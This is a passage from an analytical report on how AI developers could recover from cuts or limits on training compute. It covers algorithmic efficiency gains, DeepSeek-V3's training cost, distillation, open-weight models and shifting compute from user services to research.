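The formula also shows how quickly a fixed limit on training loses its effect. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow. If methods improved threefold a year, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after 15 months, and at 16-fold a year, after six months. This is a strong reason for the proposal to restrict research into better methods as well. The formula also applies to smaller losses. At the threefold rate, the 1.5-fold penalty for training across eight sites would take about four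 months of progress to make up.

A developer can regain its old level and still trail its rivals. The next table compares a developer that loses nine tenths of its compute with a rival of the same size that loses none. Methods improve threefold a year for both, and compute grows fivefold a year wherever its growth is unrestricted. The table shows effective compute, with the level before the cut set to 1.

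| Years after the cut | Developer, compute frozen at a tenth | Developer, compute growing again | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 22.5 | 225 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 337.5 | 3,375 |

If its compute stays frozen, the developer returns to its old level after about two years, but by then the rival has 250 times as much effective compute. The developer's lag grows from ten months at the start to 2.6 years after three years. If its compute grows again, the developer passes its old level within the first year but stays ten months behind permanently. If methods improve at Epoch AI's tenfold rate, that lag shrinks to seven months, which happens to equal the average lag of Chinese models.

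A single cut is therefore much less damaging than a lasting limit on growth. These calculations assume that both companies benefit equally from each new method, which probably overstates how well the smaller one would do.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, is the best-known case of a strong model from a developer with limited compute. DeepSeek trained it on H800s. The model's technical report, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), puts the full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, which is 58 days on 2,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the training cost is the widely reported $5.6 million.

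The GPU-hours fit what DeepSeek has published about the model. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

H800s could perform at most 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic in 2.788 million GPU-hours. The run achieved about 33% of that peak, which is near the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for these chips.

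But $5.6 million is only what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful run. It leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries, data, and serving the finished model. If the final run used the same share of research and development compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, all of that compute would cost between $25 million and $58 million. Buying 2,000 chips at $25,000 each would cost another $50 million, though the chips could also be used for later models.

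A company that repeated the final run on a cluster just below the threshold in the November 2026 rule would have no chips left for experiments during the run, so it would have to know in advance what worked.

R1 also gives a rough check on the catch-up rate. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of the training compute of o1, the OpenAI model it nearly matched on some tests. The o1 figure, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is speculative and mostly reflects the compute used to train GPT-4o, which OpenAI released eight months before R1. A tenfold saving in eight months is equivalent to about 32-fold a year, in the middle of Scher's range.

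### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Alibaba's Qwen models show a similar rate. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B, which took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, with the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later. The newer model did better on the tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold per year. It is also a reasoning model and costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

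Epoch AI found slower improvement over a longer period. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on the exam questions in MMLU, which implies that training efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

Leading developers also sometimes use less training compute for a new model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Epoch AI expected training runs to start growing again. OpenAI's total compute kept growing meanwhile, so GPT-5 isn't an example of a company succeeding with less compute overall.

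The newest Chinese models are impressive but harder to use as evidence. In DeepSeek's own tests, published in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its best model matched leading closed models on many measures of reasoning. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that a Moonshot model released in July rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key tests. Without reliable figures for the compute used for these models, nobody can say how much of their performance came from better methods. Both developers may also have used Blackwell chips, if DePue's analysis is right.

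### Whether better methods themselves need compute

Final training runs take such a small share of research and development compute that OpenAI could have lost nine tenths of that compute in 2024 and still completed the same final runs. It would have had almost nothing left for experiments, though. A restricted developer may therefore release good models for a while even though it can no longer do the research its next models need.

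A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can see what worked for them, so final training runs should take up a larger share of its research and development compute. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found weak evidence of it. MiniMax and Z.ai, both followers, still spent most of that compute on other work. Final runs took up 23% of MiniMax's compute, or about 12% without its Hailuo video models, and 12% of Z.ai's, which is close to OpenAI's share.

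Some methods also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. According to results quoted by Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. A developer that loses chips and has to do smaller training runs therefore also loses part of this advantage.

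On a logarithmic scale, this design change accounts for 72% of the gains the study found at 2023 compute levels. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and amount of training text. Over ten years, methods improved about 3,360-fold for the largest runs, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP. The estimate for the largest runs is extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth as much compute.

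*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the methods could still have been developed if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

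The two studies are compatible, because a method can take little compute to invent and still save little until someone uses it in a large training run. Barnett also counts every method equally, whereas in the other study a couple of methods produced nearly all the gains. Researchers working on eight GPUs can't tell which of their ideas will still help in a big model. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

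Compute may matter more in the future. In a September 2026 discussion of automating its own research, OpenAI wrote that compute limits progress and could become a bigger constraint as other bottlenecks disappear. If AI systems write most of the code for experiments, waiting for chips takes up a larger share of a project's time.

Better data is a partial exception, because a developer short of chips can still pay experts to write examples and check answers. But artificial data comes from running models, which takes compute. Epoch AI thinks data explains much of the measured gain in efficiency, and points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

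A developer can also copy methods instead of discovering them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But when DeepSeek publishes a method that saves compute, OpenAI can copy it and use it on far more chips. For this reason, Epoch AI doubts that a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute can make up the difference by inventing or copying methods.

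### Smaller models and cheaper arithmetic

Chan describes the three main techniques that Chinese developers use to save compute. The mixture-of-experts design cuts DeepSeek-V3's calculation to about an eighteenth of what an ordinary model of its size would need. Sparse attention lets a model compare each token with only part of the preceding text, so long documents need less computation. Quantisation reduces the resources needed to run models as well as to send updates, and Moonshot built one version of Kimi K2 to run with 4 bits per parameter.

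A mixture of experts uses only a few of its parameters at a time but has to keep all of them in memory, and very low precision makes answers worse. American companies use the same techniques, so these savings don't close the gap with them.

Smaller models are most useful for maintaining service after a cut in compute. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A developer could move such work to a small model and save its remaining chips for customers who need its best model.

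### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation can save much more compute, at least on narrow tasks. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, a Google language model, with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT.

Epoch AI estimates that 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which eight H100s could do in three days at 40% utilisation. But the developer needs a good 32-billion-parameter model to start with.

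The size of that model matters a lot. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models can also do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere, especially on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A developer can't multiply this saving by Scher's catch-up rate, because his figures already include distilled models. The saving also depends on access to a stronger model, which a rival can withdraw or limit to selected customers. A developer that wants its model to reason well in many settings will probably still need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

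### Starting from open weights

A developer can skip most of the training by starting from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A company that lost its clusters could therefore download a model of nearly current quality in hours and use its remaining compute to adapt it. Z.ai did something similar when it built GLM-5.4 on an existing model.

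This makes even a very small developer resilient, in that it can keep offering useful models, but it depends on somebody else continuing to train and release them. Epoch AI notes that companies often change their minds about open releases. Meta moved away from them and then said it planned to offer some again, while Alibaba has shown signs of releasing fewer. A restriction on only one American company would leave the supply of open models almost unchanged. If a restriction hit every large developer, the models already released would remain available, but better ones would arrive more slowly.

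Open weights don't reduce the compute needed to serve users either, because a developer with millions of customers still has to run the model for them.

### Moving chips from service to research

A company that serves many users can move compute from its services to research. This reserve has grown as AI services have become more popular. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 and about $5 billion on compute for research and development. If it had shut down its services that year, it could have increased its research compute by about a third. In 2025, inference took about half of its compute, so a shutdown could have doubled its research compute.

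After a tenfold cut, a company in OpenAI's position in 2025 could put all of its remaining chips into research. Its research compute would then fall fivefold instead of tenfold. If better methods made its compute three times as effective each year, it would make up the loss in 1.5 years instead of 2.1. It could do this only once, and it would lose its users and the income that pays for the chips. A company with rich investors might accept that for a year, but one that depends on subscriptions would probably have to cut research first.
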